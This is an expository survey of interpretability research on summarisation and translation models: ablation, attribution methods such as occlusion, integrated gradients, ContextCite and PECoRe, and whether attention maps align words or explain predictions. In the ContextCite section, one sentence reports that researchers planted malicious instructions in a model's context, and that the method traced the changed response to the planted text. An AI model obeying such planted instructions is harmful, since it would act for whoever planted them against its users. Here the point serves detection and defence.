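The Cameron example comes from *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021), which studies BART, one of the two summarisers in the entropy experiments described earlier. BART comes as a general language model and as summarisers fine-tuned (trained further) on XSum or CNN/DailyMail. All the versions use the same tokens, so their next-token distributions can be compared directly.

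Xu and Durrett let the summariser write a summary from the full article. At each step, they then gave the summary so far, without the article, to both the general language model and the summariser, and recorded each model's prediction for the next token. In some tests they also gave the summariser part of the article. Removing an input and measuring the change is called ablation.

To compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$, they added up the differences in probability over the whole vocabulary:

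$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This L1 distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no tokens in common. If two models both give "Khan" 0.99, the distance is at most 0.02, because each has only 0.01 left for other tokens. If one gives "Cameron" 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the distance is at least 1.96, with 0.98 from "Cameron" and at least 0.98 from all other tokens. Xu and Durrett considered the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but found it very unstable with such a large vocabulary.

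### The mayoral election story

The article describes a rally for the Conservative candidate, Zac Goldsmith, at which the prime minister warned against a Labour victory. Xu and Durrett used a method called occlusion to find the most important word in the article for each of five words in BART's summary. They then showed BART only that word, or masked it in the full article.

| Next word in summary | Top article word | No article | Only top word shown | Full article | Top word masked |
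|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | minister | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| for | Labour | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| mayoral | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Sadiq (first token) | Khan | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Khan | Jeremy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The word "minister" was almost enough to produce "Cameron", but it wasn't necessary, since other words in the article could have the same effect. The article's opening calls him "the prime minister" without naming him. The model probably got the speaker's office from the article and his name from training, so a word like this can't be attributed to just one of them.

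The article's "Khan" had no effect on the probability of "Sadiq" when it appeared alone, but masking it in the full article cut that probability from 0.97 to 0.38. No single word explains "mayoral", which seems to depend on a combination of clues.

The model could predict "Khan" without the article, but only because the summary already contained "Sadiq", which it needed the article to predict. The full name therefore depended on the article, even though "Khan" appears not to when tested separately.

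### How many words need the article?

For each token in a summary, Xu and Durrett measure how far the full summariser's prediction is from the general language model's and from that of the summariser without an article. On XSum, both distances were below 0.5 for 17.6% of tokens, which they call language-model-like, and above 0.5 for 69.6%, which they call context-dependent.

For another 2.5% of tokens, the full summariser's predictions were close to those of the general language model but far from those of its own version without an article. Xu and Durrett link these tokens to pretraining, the general training that came before fine-tuning. The pattern was reversed for 2.1%, which suggests that those tokens came from fine-tuning. About 8% of tokens fell between the categories. Xu and Durrett set the boundaries by eye, but most tokens lay near the corners or edges of the range, so moving the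 boundaries would change little.

About half of the language-model-like tokens were prepositions or determiners, such as "of" and "the". Another 13.5% were nouns, including predictable ones such as "Nations" after "United".

A summariser can need the article to choose a word that the article doesn't contain, so the 69.6% is plausible even for XSum, where summaries often use such words. BART wrote "UCI", the initials of cycling's governing body, in a summary about the mountain biker Rachel Atherton, whom it called "Laura". The initials were not in the article. No single sentence from the article raised the probability of "UCI" above 0.16, but two sentences together raised it to 0.71.

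Xu and Durrett also ran the summariser on each sentence separately and recorded the highest probability it gave the original token across these runs. On CNN/DailyMail, this probability was at least 0.95 for three quarters of tokens, as expected from a model that mostly copies. On XSum, it was 0.69 or less for a quarter of tokens.

A word can depend on the article and still be wrong. One article reported that the dressage horse Valegro would retire after the Rio Olympics. The model's summary drew on two sentences of the article but wrongly had the rider, Charlotte Dujardin, retiring.

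### Phrases remembered from training

Some of the general language model's predictions were suspiciously accurate. Given the start of a CNN/DailyMail summary about a woman desperate to emulate "Kylie", it gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99. The summariser, run without the article, gave the same probability to "Min", the start of "Minogue". The words up to that point don't show which Kylie is meant, so Xu and Durrett suspected that the summary was in the language model's training data.

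To check, Xu and Durrett searched OpenWebText, a collection of web pages of the kind used in pretraining, for pages from the months around the dataset's test articles. They found matches for 512 of the 11,490 test examples (4.46%), counting a page as a match if it shared more than three seven-word sequences with the human summary. Over 90% of the matches contained large chunks of the summary. They couldn't confirm exactly which pages BART had trained on, but thought 4.46% was more likely too low than too high.

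This makes it likely that the language model had memorised some summaries, but it doesn't show that the summariser relied on that memory. In another example, the language model and the full summariser both continued "man of the" with "match", while the summariser without an article predicted "year". But according to the article, the footballer Danny Welbeck was man of the match, so the full summariser may have taken the word from there. The 2.5% is therefore a set of suspected cases, some of which may not be remembered words.

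The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger, because in these cases the summariser could predict the words without being given an article and the general language model could not. For example, 0.5% of XSum's summaries open with a phrase introducing the BBC's "series of letters from African journalists". In XSum's training summaries, "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time, compared with 3% in CNN/DailyMail.

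### Finding the words that mattered

Once ablation has shown that a prediction depends on the article, attribution can help find which words it depends on. An attribution method scores each input token by how much it contributed to a chosen output token. One such method, occlusion, masks one input token at a time and records how far the output token's probability falls.

Occlusion can fail when the article contains the same clue twice. Suppose either of two clues, $a$ and $b$, is enough for the model to predict the right word, and each equals 1 when present and 0 when absent. A simple formula for this is $F(a,b) = a + b - ab$. With both clues present, $F$ is 1. Removing either one leaves $F$ at 1, so occlusion gives both clues a score of 0. The gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change in each clue, is also 0 when both are present.

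Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the gradient at many points between an input with everything masked, $x'$, and the real input, $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, as both clues rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each falls steadily from 1 to 0. Each gradient averages 0.5, so each clue gets half the credit.

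Xu and Durrett tested the methods on context-dependent XSum tokens. They gave the summariser either only the tokens or sentences that a method ranked highest, or the full article with those masked or removed. They then measured the average surprisal of the token the summariser had originally written, which was 4.61 nats with no article and 0.92 with the full one. A good method should give low surprisal when only its choices are included and high surprisal when they are taken away.

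| Method | 16 tokens shown | 16 tokens masked | 1 sentence shown | 1 sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.52 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 1.04 |
| Occlusion | 2.23 | 2.98 | 1.97 | **1.86** |
| Attention weights | 2.33 | 3.33 | 1.93 | 1.59 |
| Gradient × input | 2.19 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| Integrated gradients | **2.08** | **3.46** | **1.68** | 1.74 |

Integrated gradients did best overall, although occlusion was better at finding the one sentence whose removal hurt the prediction most. Even with the best 16 tokens, surprisal was 2.08 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%, versus 40% with the full article.

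This ranking may not hold for current language models. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a bias in newer tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's 0.3, the first keeps about twice as much text and may look better for that reason alone. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected amount of text. On Llama and Mistral models, no method was then consistently best at picking out words that were enough on their own for the model to reproduce its output.

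### Source and context in translation

A translation model can also draw on either the source sentence or the translation it has written so far. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measures how much each contributes without removing either. Its method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the score of the model's top next token backwards through the network. At each unit, it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, inputs that contributed 3, 1 and −2 receive 75%, 25% and nothing. The total stays constant, so the shares of the source and the earlier translation sum to 1.

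In English–French translation, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply at the token that ends the sentence. It also fell at every position when Voita and colleagues replaced the translation so far with the start of an unrelated French sentence, even when that start was only one token long. They think the model was starting to hallucinate, continuing the French text and making little use of the English. Models trained on more data generally gave the source a larger share.

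These shares depend on the rule for dividing the score. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions because the patterns did not look reasonable to them when they included negative ones. A source share of 30% also doesn't measure how the prediction would change without the source.

In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) also compared a model's output with and without context, in this case the sentences before the one to be translated. Those sentences can matter because French, for example, has a masculine and a feminine word for "they", and often only an earlier sentence shows which is right.

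The PECoRe framework first has the model translate a sentence with its context. It then feeds the same translation, token by token, to the model without the context, and measures the KL divergence between the predictions with and without context at each step. It treats tokens with unusually large divergence as context-sensitive, then uses gradients to identify the context words behind each shift.

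PECoRe can find effects that nobody thought to look for. In a text about a rugby tournament, a model translated the score "26-00" as "26:00", like a time of day. PECoRe traced this to "10:00", the starting time in the previous sentence. Without that sentence, the model wrote only "26".

The comparison also showed that a model can choose correctly without needing the context. On a test of ambiguous pronouns, the larger of two OpusMT models, fine-tuned on texts with context, chose the right word in 83% of cases, but it needed the context to do so in only 58% of all cases. Sarti and colleagues attribute the other 25% to the model's general tendencies, such as choosing the masculine form by default.

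### Tracing an answer to supplied documents

Many current systems give a language model several documents and ask it to answer from them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, extended source removal to this setting. ContextCite repeatedly removes a random half or so of the sentences and records the probability $p$ of the model's original statement. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

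$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ was present and 0 if not, and the weight $w_j$ is that sentence's score. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero. This makes 32 runs enough even for a context of 98 sentences.

In one example, Llama 3 70B answered that Steven Wilson had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The passage about the album's release scored highest, at 7.96, followed by the passage about Wilson's work with the band, at 5.17. If the linear formula holds, including the second passage multiplied the odds of the answer by about 176.

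Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, that sentence caused the claim but does not support it. The difference also matters for security. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context and the instructions changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

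A document can also appear to support a statement that it did not influence. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted PECoRe to look for such cases. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. The model cited a document about home security, and a separate program for checking support classified the statement as supported. But the document only described using a code to stop an alarm that has already gone off, and the adapted PECoRe found no influence from it. In another run, the same model wrote that a person could cancel the alarm at the keypad, and the method did find that the document had influenced the statement.

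ContextCite can miss influence that passes through the model's own earlier words. If a document gives someone's birth year as 1990, a model may write the year and then calculate that the person is 34. Removing the document has little effect on "34", because the birth year is already in the answer. The same problem arises with "Khan" after "Sadiq". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses it by using a graph to trace influence through the earlier parts of the answer. In one example, the graph found all three prompt sentences that the answer depended on, while ordinary attribution found only one.

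Other work from 2025 reduces the computation that attribution takes, or attributes statements as the model writes them. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use the results of earlier runs to choose which passages to remove next, which cuts the number of runs by up to 30%. Their method needs only token log-probabilities, so it can work with a commercial model if the provider returns them. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) labels each document with a special token and uses the scores of these tokens during writing to estimate which documents contributed to each statement.

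### When the model already knows the answer

If a model learned a fact in training, removing a document that states the fact may have no effect. This is the same problem as with the two clues, except that one clue is in the model's parameters, so masking the text doesn't remove it. A low attribution score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content in training.

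Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on a set of cybersecurity documents. Scores from three of the four attribution methods, including ContextCite, shifted downwards after fine-tuning. Scores from the fourth, which compares the model's internal vectors, changed only slightly.

They then gave the models questions with six passages each, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from other documents, and used the attribution scores to guess which passages came from the fine-tuning set. The best method was right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This test is somewhat harsh because the labels record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it. Still, it shows that these scores cannot separate what a model read in the prompt from what it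 had learned before.

### Does removing the source change more than the information?

Summarisers built on BART were trained on articles paired with summaries, so a missing article is an unfamiliar input. This could distort their predictions, making it misleading to compare them with predictions made when the article is present.

Xu and Durrett claim only that if the summariser makes nearly the same prediction without the article, the summary so far is sufficient to explain that prediction. They acknowledge that the full model may still work differently inside. Voita and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study that trained a second decoder to translate without seeing the source. Even when that decoder matched the main model's predictions, this did not prove that the main model ignored the source.

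This is a good defence of the language-model-like category, since confusion is unlikely to produce "Khan" with a probability of 0.99. It is a weaker defence of the context-dependent category, where a prediction could change because the model lost information or because the input was strange. The tests with partial articles help separate these two explanations. An article consisting only of the word "minister" is about as strange as no article, yet it raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90. The attribution methods also gave similar results whether Xu and Durrett used whole sentences or isolated tokens.

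As a further check, Xu and Durrett fine-tuned another BART model to write summaries from an empty input, so that it was trained to work without an article. Its top prediction matched that of the ordinary summariser, also run without an article, in 55% of cases. They consider this fairly high, because about 70% of tokens depend on the article and two models without it would naturally guess differently. A better test would report agreement separately for the language-model-like tokens, where the two models ought to agree.

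Sarti and colleagues dealt with the problem during training by fine-tuning their translation models with zero to four preceding sentences, so the training data included inputs without context.

Current language models often answer questions without any document, so the objection has less force for them. But adding a document can change an answer whatever the document says. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a 2024 study of six language models in which, in over 60% of cases, adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made the models disregard an answer they had given correctly without it. So if an answer changes when a document is removed, the cause may be that the model no longer has any document, rather than that it lost what this one said.

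One could control for this by replacing the document with unrelated text, but that text can also affect the model's answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models and found that unrelated prose can act much like coherent supporting context. Rewording the question alone changed how often a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points. A comparison using one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model's general behaviour.

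Another option is to keep the document and change its facts. *MemoReason* (2026) compares models' answers based on factual documents with their answers based on fictitious versions. Some questions had answers that were stated in the text but differed between versions. On these questions, all nine models did worse with the fictitious documents, six of them significantly. This suggests that memory helped with the factual documents, but doesn't prove that the models were reciting remembered answers.

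## Do attention maps show which source words a translation came from?

A translation model computes attention weights as it translates, so inspecting them doesn't take the extra computation needed to remove parts of the source and run the model again. For several years, many researchers read these weights as a record of which source words each translated word came from. This works fairly well for nouns and numbers but badly for many function words. In a transformer, the largest weight may fall on a full stop that contributes almost nothing to the output.

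### The first maps

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to help models translate long sentences. Earlier encoder-decoder models packed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their translations got much worse as sentences got longer. The new model, a recurrent network, kept one vector for each source word. Before writing each word of the translation, it averaged these vectors using a new set of attention weights.

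Bahdanau and colleagues described a weight as the probability that the new word was "aligned to, or translated from" a given source word. They drew the weights for four English–French translations as grids, and the grids looked sensible. Most of the strong weights lay along the diagonal, since the two languages have similar word order. Where the order differed, the strong weights still matched French words to their English counterparts. When "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", the strongest weight for "zone" was on "Area", and the strongest weights for the next two French words were on "Economic" and then "European".

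Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, found similar patterns in an English–German model and thought them significant because the model had been trained only to translate, not to align words.

But four grids are a small sample, and they contain some odd links too. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, points to one grid in which the weights linking "said" to "dit", its French equivalent, and to a punctuation mark are nearly equal. In another example, the model translated "the man" as "l'homme" and put weight on both "the" and "man" when writing "l'". The weight on "man" is reasonable because the French word for "the" depends on the noun, but in a dictionary sense "l'" translates only "the".

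### Scoring a map as an alignment

A word alignment links the words of a sentence to the corresponding words of its translation. A word can have several links or none. The German "übermorgen", for example, links to all four words of "the day after tomorrow". Before neural networks replaced them, statistical translation systems learned their tables of phrases from such links, so researchers already had good alignment software and test sets with links drawn by people.

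Annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. If $A$ is the set of links a method proposes, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible ones (which include the sure ones), the alignment error rate is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose the annotators align "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" with "I have read the book", marking four links as sure (Ich–I, gelesen–read, das–the, Buch–book) and one as only possible (habe–have). A method proposes five links and gets one wrong, linking "the" to "Buch" instead of "das". Three of its links are sure and four are at least possible, so the error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or 22%. If it also linked "read" to the full stop instead of "gelesen", the rate would rise to 44%. A method that proposed only the four sure links would have an error rate of 0%, because the link for "have" is optional.

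Researchers usually turn an attention map into an alignment by linking each translated word to the source word with the largest weight. They then compare these links with ones that annotators drew for a human translation. Because the model might not have produced that translation itself, researchers feed it to the model word by word and record the weights. The resulting error rate describes how the model handles a translation it was given rather than one it wrote.

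### Good translations with misaligned maps

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the attention of recurrent models with word links from fast_align, an automatic aligner. The source word with the largest attention weight was the one fast_align chose for 78.0% of words from Czech to English, 77.2% from English to German, 76.1% from English to Czech, 73.4% from English to Russian and 72.5% from Russian to English, but only 14.9% from German to English.

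In a German–English example, every link in the attention map appeared to be off by one position, yet the translations were good. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation and called the result an outlier, though they had seen equally large mismatches with other training data. So a model can translate well while its attention map consistently points to the wrong words, and a reader couldn't tell this from the translation.

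Some of the disagreement in the other five directions must come from fast_align, which also makes mistakes. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, avoided this problem by using human alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. They trained two recurrent models to translate from German to English. In one, each step also received the result of the previous step's attention. That model translated better than the simpler one and had an alignment error rate of 37%, compared with the simpler model's 60%. GIZA++, a statistical aligner, had an error rate of 31%.

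The results by part of speech suggest that attention need not match the alignment as closely as possible. In the better model, 68% of the attention for nouns fell on the aligned words, but only 49% for verbs, even though annotators had linked nouns to 1.1 source words on average and verbs to 1.2. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. Much of the remaining attention for verbs went to adverbs and negation (16%) and to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects (9% each), all of which can affect the choice or form of a verb.

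Ghader and Monz concluded that translating verbs requires attention to these other words. Their comparison with nouns only weakly supports this, because nouns may be harder to predict for unrelated reasons, such as how many there are to choose from. Among nouns alone, predictions tended to be worse when attention strayed from the alignment, while among verbs alone there was little connection. Straying from the alignment therefore probably didn't harm the predictions of verbs, but this doesn't show that it improved them.

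Some of the attention outside the aligned words also went to punctuation, which is hard to explain as useful context. The share was 14% for verbs and 16% for nouns.

### Weight on the end of the sentence

Transformers show the same pattern more strongly. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) offer an explanation in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, where NMT stands for neural machine translation. They trained a German–English transformer with six layers and four heads per layer on 1.9 million sentence pairs, then extracted word links from each layer's cross-attention, averaged over its heads. Even in the layer with the best alignments, 60.6% of the wrong links went to the source sentence's final full stop or to the special token that marks its end.

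These tokens carry very little information about how to translate any word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the model had learned to give the end marker a value vector with a length close to zero in every head. When they trained five models from different random starting points, one did this with the full stop instead.

A head's weights must sum to 1, so it can't turn itself off when the source isn't useful. But it can put most of its weight on the end marker, whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the other value vectors have a length of about 4. A head that spreads all its weight over them can output a vector of length up to about 4. If 0.9 of the weight goes to the end marker instead, the output has a length of at most about 0.4. The decoder adds this output to the vector it has built from the translation so far, and that vector then dominates the sum. Ferrando and Costa-jussà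 argue that the model uses the end marker this way to regulate how much the source and the translation so far each contribute.

To check, they measured the two contributions without using attention. They added random noise to the source tokens' input vectors, about 1% of each vector's length, and recorded how much the probability of the next token varied over many runs. Then they did the same with the translation so far. If noise in the source barely changes the probability, the source contributes little.

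One of their examples begins "Herr Kommissar, liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen!", which the human translator rendered as "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen". The token "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English before it, above all on "ladies", and much of its cross-attention was on the final German tokens. The same happened with "by" after "begin" and with "for" after "thanking". The model writes the surname "Burtone" in three pieces. The first piece depended almost entirely on the German, while the later pieces also depended on the earlier ones.

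The attention map for "gentlemen" is wrong as an alignment, because the word naturally corresponds to "Kollegen". Someone who used the map to highlight matching words for a human translator would highlight a full stop instead. But the map correctly indicates that the model produced "gentlemen" mostly from the English phrase it had already begun, as long as the reader knows that weight on the end marker means little came from the source. Researchers have also tried using attention maps to detect hallucinated translations, which a later section covers.

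Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted the tokens in the whole test set that had more than half their attention on the final tokens. The table shows their counts beside the earlier figures for recurrent models.

| Part of speech | Attention on aligned words (Ghader and Monz) | Tokens with most attention on final tokens (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 73% | 6.8% |
| Nouns | 68% | 24% |
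| Adjectives | 66% | 13.1% |
| Adverbs | 50% | 17.3% |
| Verbs | 49% | 12.4% |
| Prepositions | 47% | 49.1% |
| Determiners | 45% | 9.4% |
| Pronouns | 45% | 14% |
| Particles | 36% | 33.9% |

Prepositions and particles fit the explanation well, since the words before them often determine them. Determiners show a different kind of misalignment. Their attention fell on the aligned word less than half the time in the recurrent model, but in the transformer it rarely settled on the final tokens. It probably goes to the following noun, as with "l'homme", and Ferrando and Costa-jussà list function words linked to the next content word as a separate kind of error. Nouns do worse in the transformer than the recurrent model's results would suggest, possibly because they include words like "gentlemen" and the last pieces of split words, whose attention also tended to go to the final tokens.

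This evidence is only correlational and comes from one language pair. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not test whether moving weight off the end marker inside a running model would raise the source's contribution. The effect on a single head's output can be calculated from the near-zero vectors, but that calculation doesn't show how the rest of the network would respond.

### Correcting for vector size

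If empty vectors cause much of the trouble, an obvious remedy is to take the vectors into account. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had proposed this a year earlier. They write a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is that position's value vector after the head's output matrix. The contribution of position $j$ is then the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, where a plain attention map shows only $\alpha_{ij}$.

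If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to a full stop and 0.2 to "Buch", and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.3 and 3, then "Buch" contributes more (0.2 × 3 = 0.60) than the full stop (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) despite its smaller weight.

This happens with particular tokens. Earlier researchers had found that BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text but isn't built to write it, put very large weights on a separator token, although changing those weights made no difference to its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. Common words also generally had shorter vectors than rare ones. For most other tokens the lengths varied much less, so the correction will often leave the ranking unchanged.

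Kobayashi and colleagues then tested the correction on alignments from a German–English transformer. They had to decide whether to link each set of weights to the English word the decoder has just received or to the word it is about to write. When the decoder has just received "a" and is about to write "student", heads in the early layers attend to "ein" ("a"), while heads in the later layers attend to "Schüler" ("student"). The table gives alignment error rates for both choices, using the best layer in each case. Masking means ignoring the weights on the final tokens, and the last attention method also gives more influence to heads that affect the prediction more.

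| Source word chosen by | Linked to next word | Linked to word just written |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Largest weighted vector (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Largest weight after masking (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) | 39.3% | 23.5% |
| Masking and head importance (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) | 38.5% | 22.1% |
| GIZA++ | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Correcting for vector size lowers the error rate by about five or six percentage points. Masking the final tokens lowers it slightly more, which suggests that these tokens were the main problem and that the correct source word often had the next-largest weight. Shifting the map by one word helps far more than either, cutting the rate from 47.7% to 29.8%. Nobody has shown that the same cause explains the seemingly similar pattern in Koehn and Knowles's German–English maps, which came from a different kind of network.

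The better score comes from linking the weights to the word just written. Those weights show which German word the model associates with an English word it has already received, rather than what the model drew on to choose that word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà made this objection and used the worse-scoring version for their own analysis because they wanted to explain predictions.

The error rate also depends heavily on the layer. Averaged over all six layers, the error rate for plain weights was about 68%, whether they were matched to the word just written or to the next word. Picking the best layer normally requires human alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues could find it without them for the word just written, because the layer with the longest weighted vectors was also the best aligned. For the next word, the same rule picked a layer with an error rate of 83%.

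A vector's length is also an incomplete measure of its contribution. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out when the head adds them, though each looks important on its own. The vector at the position of "Buch" also still carries information from other words.

People who only want an alignment now have better options. Li's survey lists error rates of 17.9% for the best method that reads links from a translation model's attention without further training, 18.7% for GIZA++, and 11.4% for a multilingual model trained on examples of word alignments. *TransAlign* (2025) runs both sentences through a translation model's encoder and links the words whose output vectors are most similar, without using attention weights.

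### Large language models that translate

Decoder-only models have no cross-attention, but some of their self-attention heads attend to the source words being translated, much as cross-attention does. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a small set of these heads in every language model it studied, and largely the same heads were active for different language pairs. Removing them made translation much worse, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

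*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses heads of this kind for live speech translation. The system drafts a few words with Gemma-4 E4B, a small Google model, while the speaker is still talking. If the attention peak for a drafted word falls more than one token beyond the source words heard so far, the system discards that word and the rest of the draft, and waits. To choose the heads, Fuxa and Macháček scored all 336 in the model on how often each head's largest weight within the source fell on the aligned token, and kept the best eight for each language pair.

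| Translation from English | Best 8 heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |
| Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |

These are accuracies, so higher is better, and they aren't comparable with the error rates above. They also depend on reference links from another language model, GPT-5-mini, and such links can be wrong. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a bilingual annotator checked links that a language model had made between English and Chinese. One of the main errors was linking a model's own commentary to source words that the commentary didn't translate. Such errors seem to have little effect on which heads are chosen, since 48 of the top 50 heads for Chinese were the same when two different models supplied the links.

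The system translated into German and Italian clearly better than the baselines at similar delays, with mixed results for Chinese. The choice of heads made little difference. In a German test, using all 336 heads gave almost the same translation quality (0.885 against 0.879 on an automatic scale), with slightly more delay. So a rough alignment may be enough to decide when to wait.

Even with selected heads, only 17% of the drafted words' attention went to the source in 78 test texts. Another 81% went to the instructions and the translation already accepted, and 2% to the draft itself. The system uses only where attention peaks within the source, which is enough for its purpose.

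Only some of the heads that matter for translation concentrate on source words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, gave LLaMA-2-7B prompts asking it to translate a single word, such as "book" into Chinese. They then replaced each head's output with its output from a similar prompt that didn't ask for a translation, and measured the change in the correct word's score. Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect. The researchers examined these heads using attention weighted by value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had recommended. Some concentrated on the source word, others on the name of the target language or the colon before the answer, and a third group on neighbouring tokens. Switching off the important heads greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off random ones changed it by no more than about 2%.

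*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division with whole sentences, which are a harder case than single words. Across three families of models and 20 translation directions, one small set of heads controlled which language the model wrote in and another preserved the meaning. Disabling either set disrupted mainly its own function. A head that makes the output German can be essential to every word of a translation even if its attention weights don't match those words to source words.

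These experiments are stronger evidence than the 2014 grids because they change the model and observe the result. But they show what a head does for translation in general, not that a particular weight on "Buch" produced a particular "book". They also leave open whether Ferrando and Costa-jussà's account applies to current models. Large language models put heavy weight on a few uninformative tokens, known as attention sinks. But a decoder-only model can also reduce the source's contribution by shifting weight to the instructions or to its own earlier words, so it may not need to put that weight on a full stop in the source.

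## Can attention explain why a model chose a word?

Attention weights can indicate which words determined an output, but the weights alone aren't enough to confirm it. In 2019, researchers showed that they could drastically change a text classifier's attention weights while barely changing its prediction. Later work found individual attention heads that language models depend on for copying and retrieval. The best evidence for what these heads do came from switching them off, rather than from looking at their weights.

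### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible if it makes sense to a person. Suppose a model rates a film review as negative and a heatmap highlights the word "waste". Most readers would find that explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model based its rating on the review's length. A heatmap that highlights the reviewer's name looks like nonsense, but it is faithful if the model relied on a learned association between that name and negative reviews.

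A person can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it. To check whether it is faithful, they have to predict what changing part of the input or the model would do, then make the change and compare the result with the prediction. The 2019 dispute was largely about which changes make a fair test.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models with a single attention layer. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, the attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included rating film reviews, sorting news stories, recognising diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about a text.

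"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights faithfully explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. The paper compares the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradient and with their ranking by how much the prediction changed when each word was removed. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. For film reviews from IMDb, attention's average τ was about 0.37 with gradients, or agreement on roughly 68% of pairs, and about 0.30 with removing words. The two other measures generally agreed with each other better than with attention.

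Some of this disagreement may not matter, because a long review has many irrelevant words and τ counts their order as much as that of the important ones. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between the other two measures.

They also reasoned that different weights should give different predictions. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the model had put high weight on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The search moved the high weight to "was", and the output was still 0.01. In every dataset, the search found such alternatives for many texts,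 and they often differed from the original weights almost as much as possible.

The final layer's score is a weighted average of one score per word. Suppose the recurrent network has spread the negative tone of a review so widely that the words' scores are −4.5, −4.6, −4.6 and −4.7. Any attention weights that sum to 1 then give a final score between −4.7 and −4.5, and a probability between 0.009 and 0.011 that the review is positive. Changing the weights barely affects the prediction because every word's vector already encodes the review's negative tone.

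Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions for these records a lot, probably because only a few words in them clearly indicate the disease.

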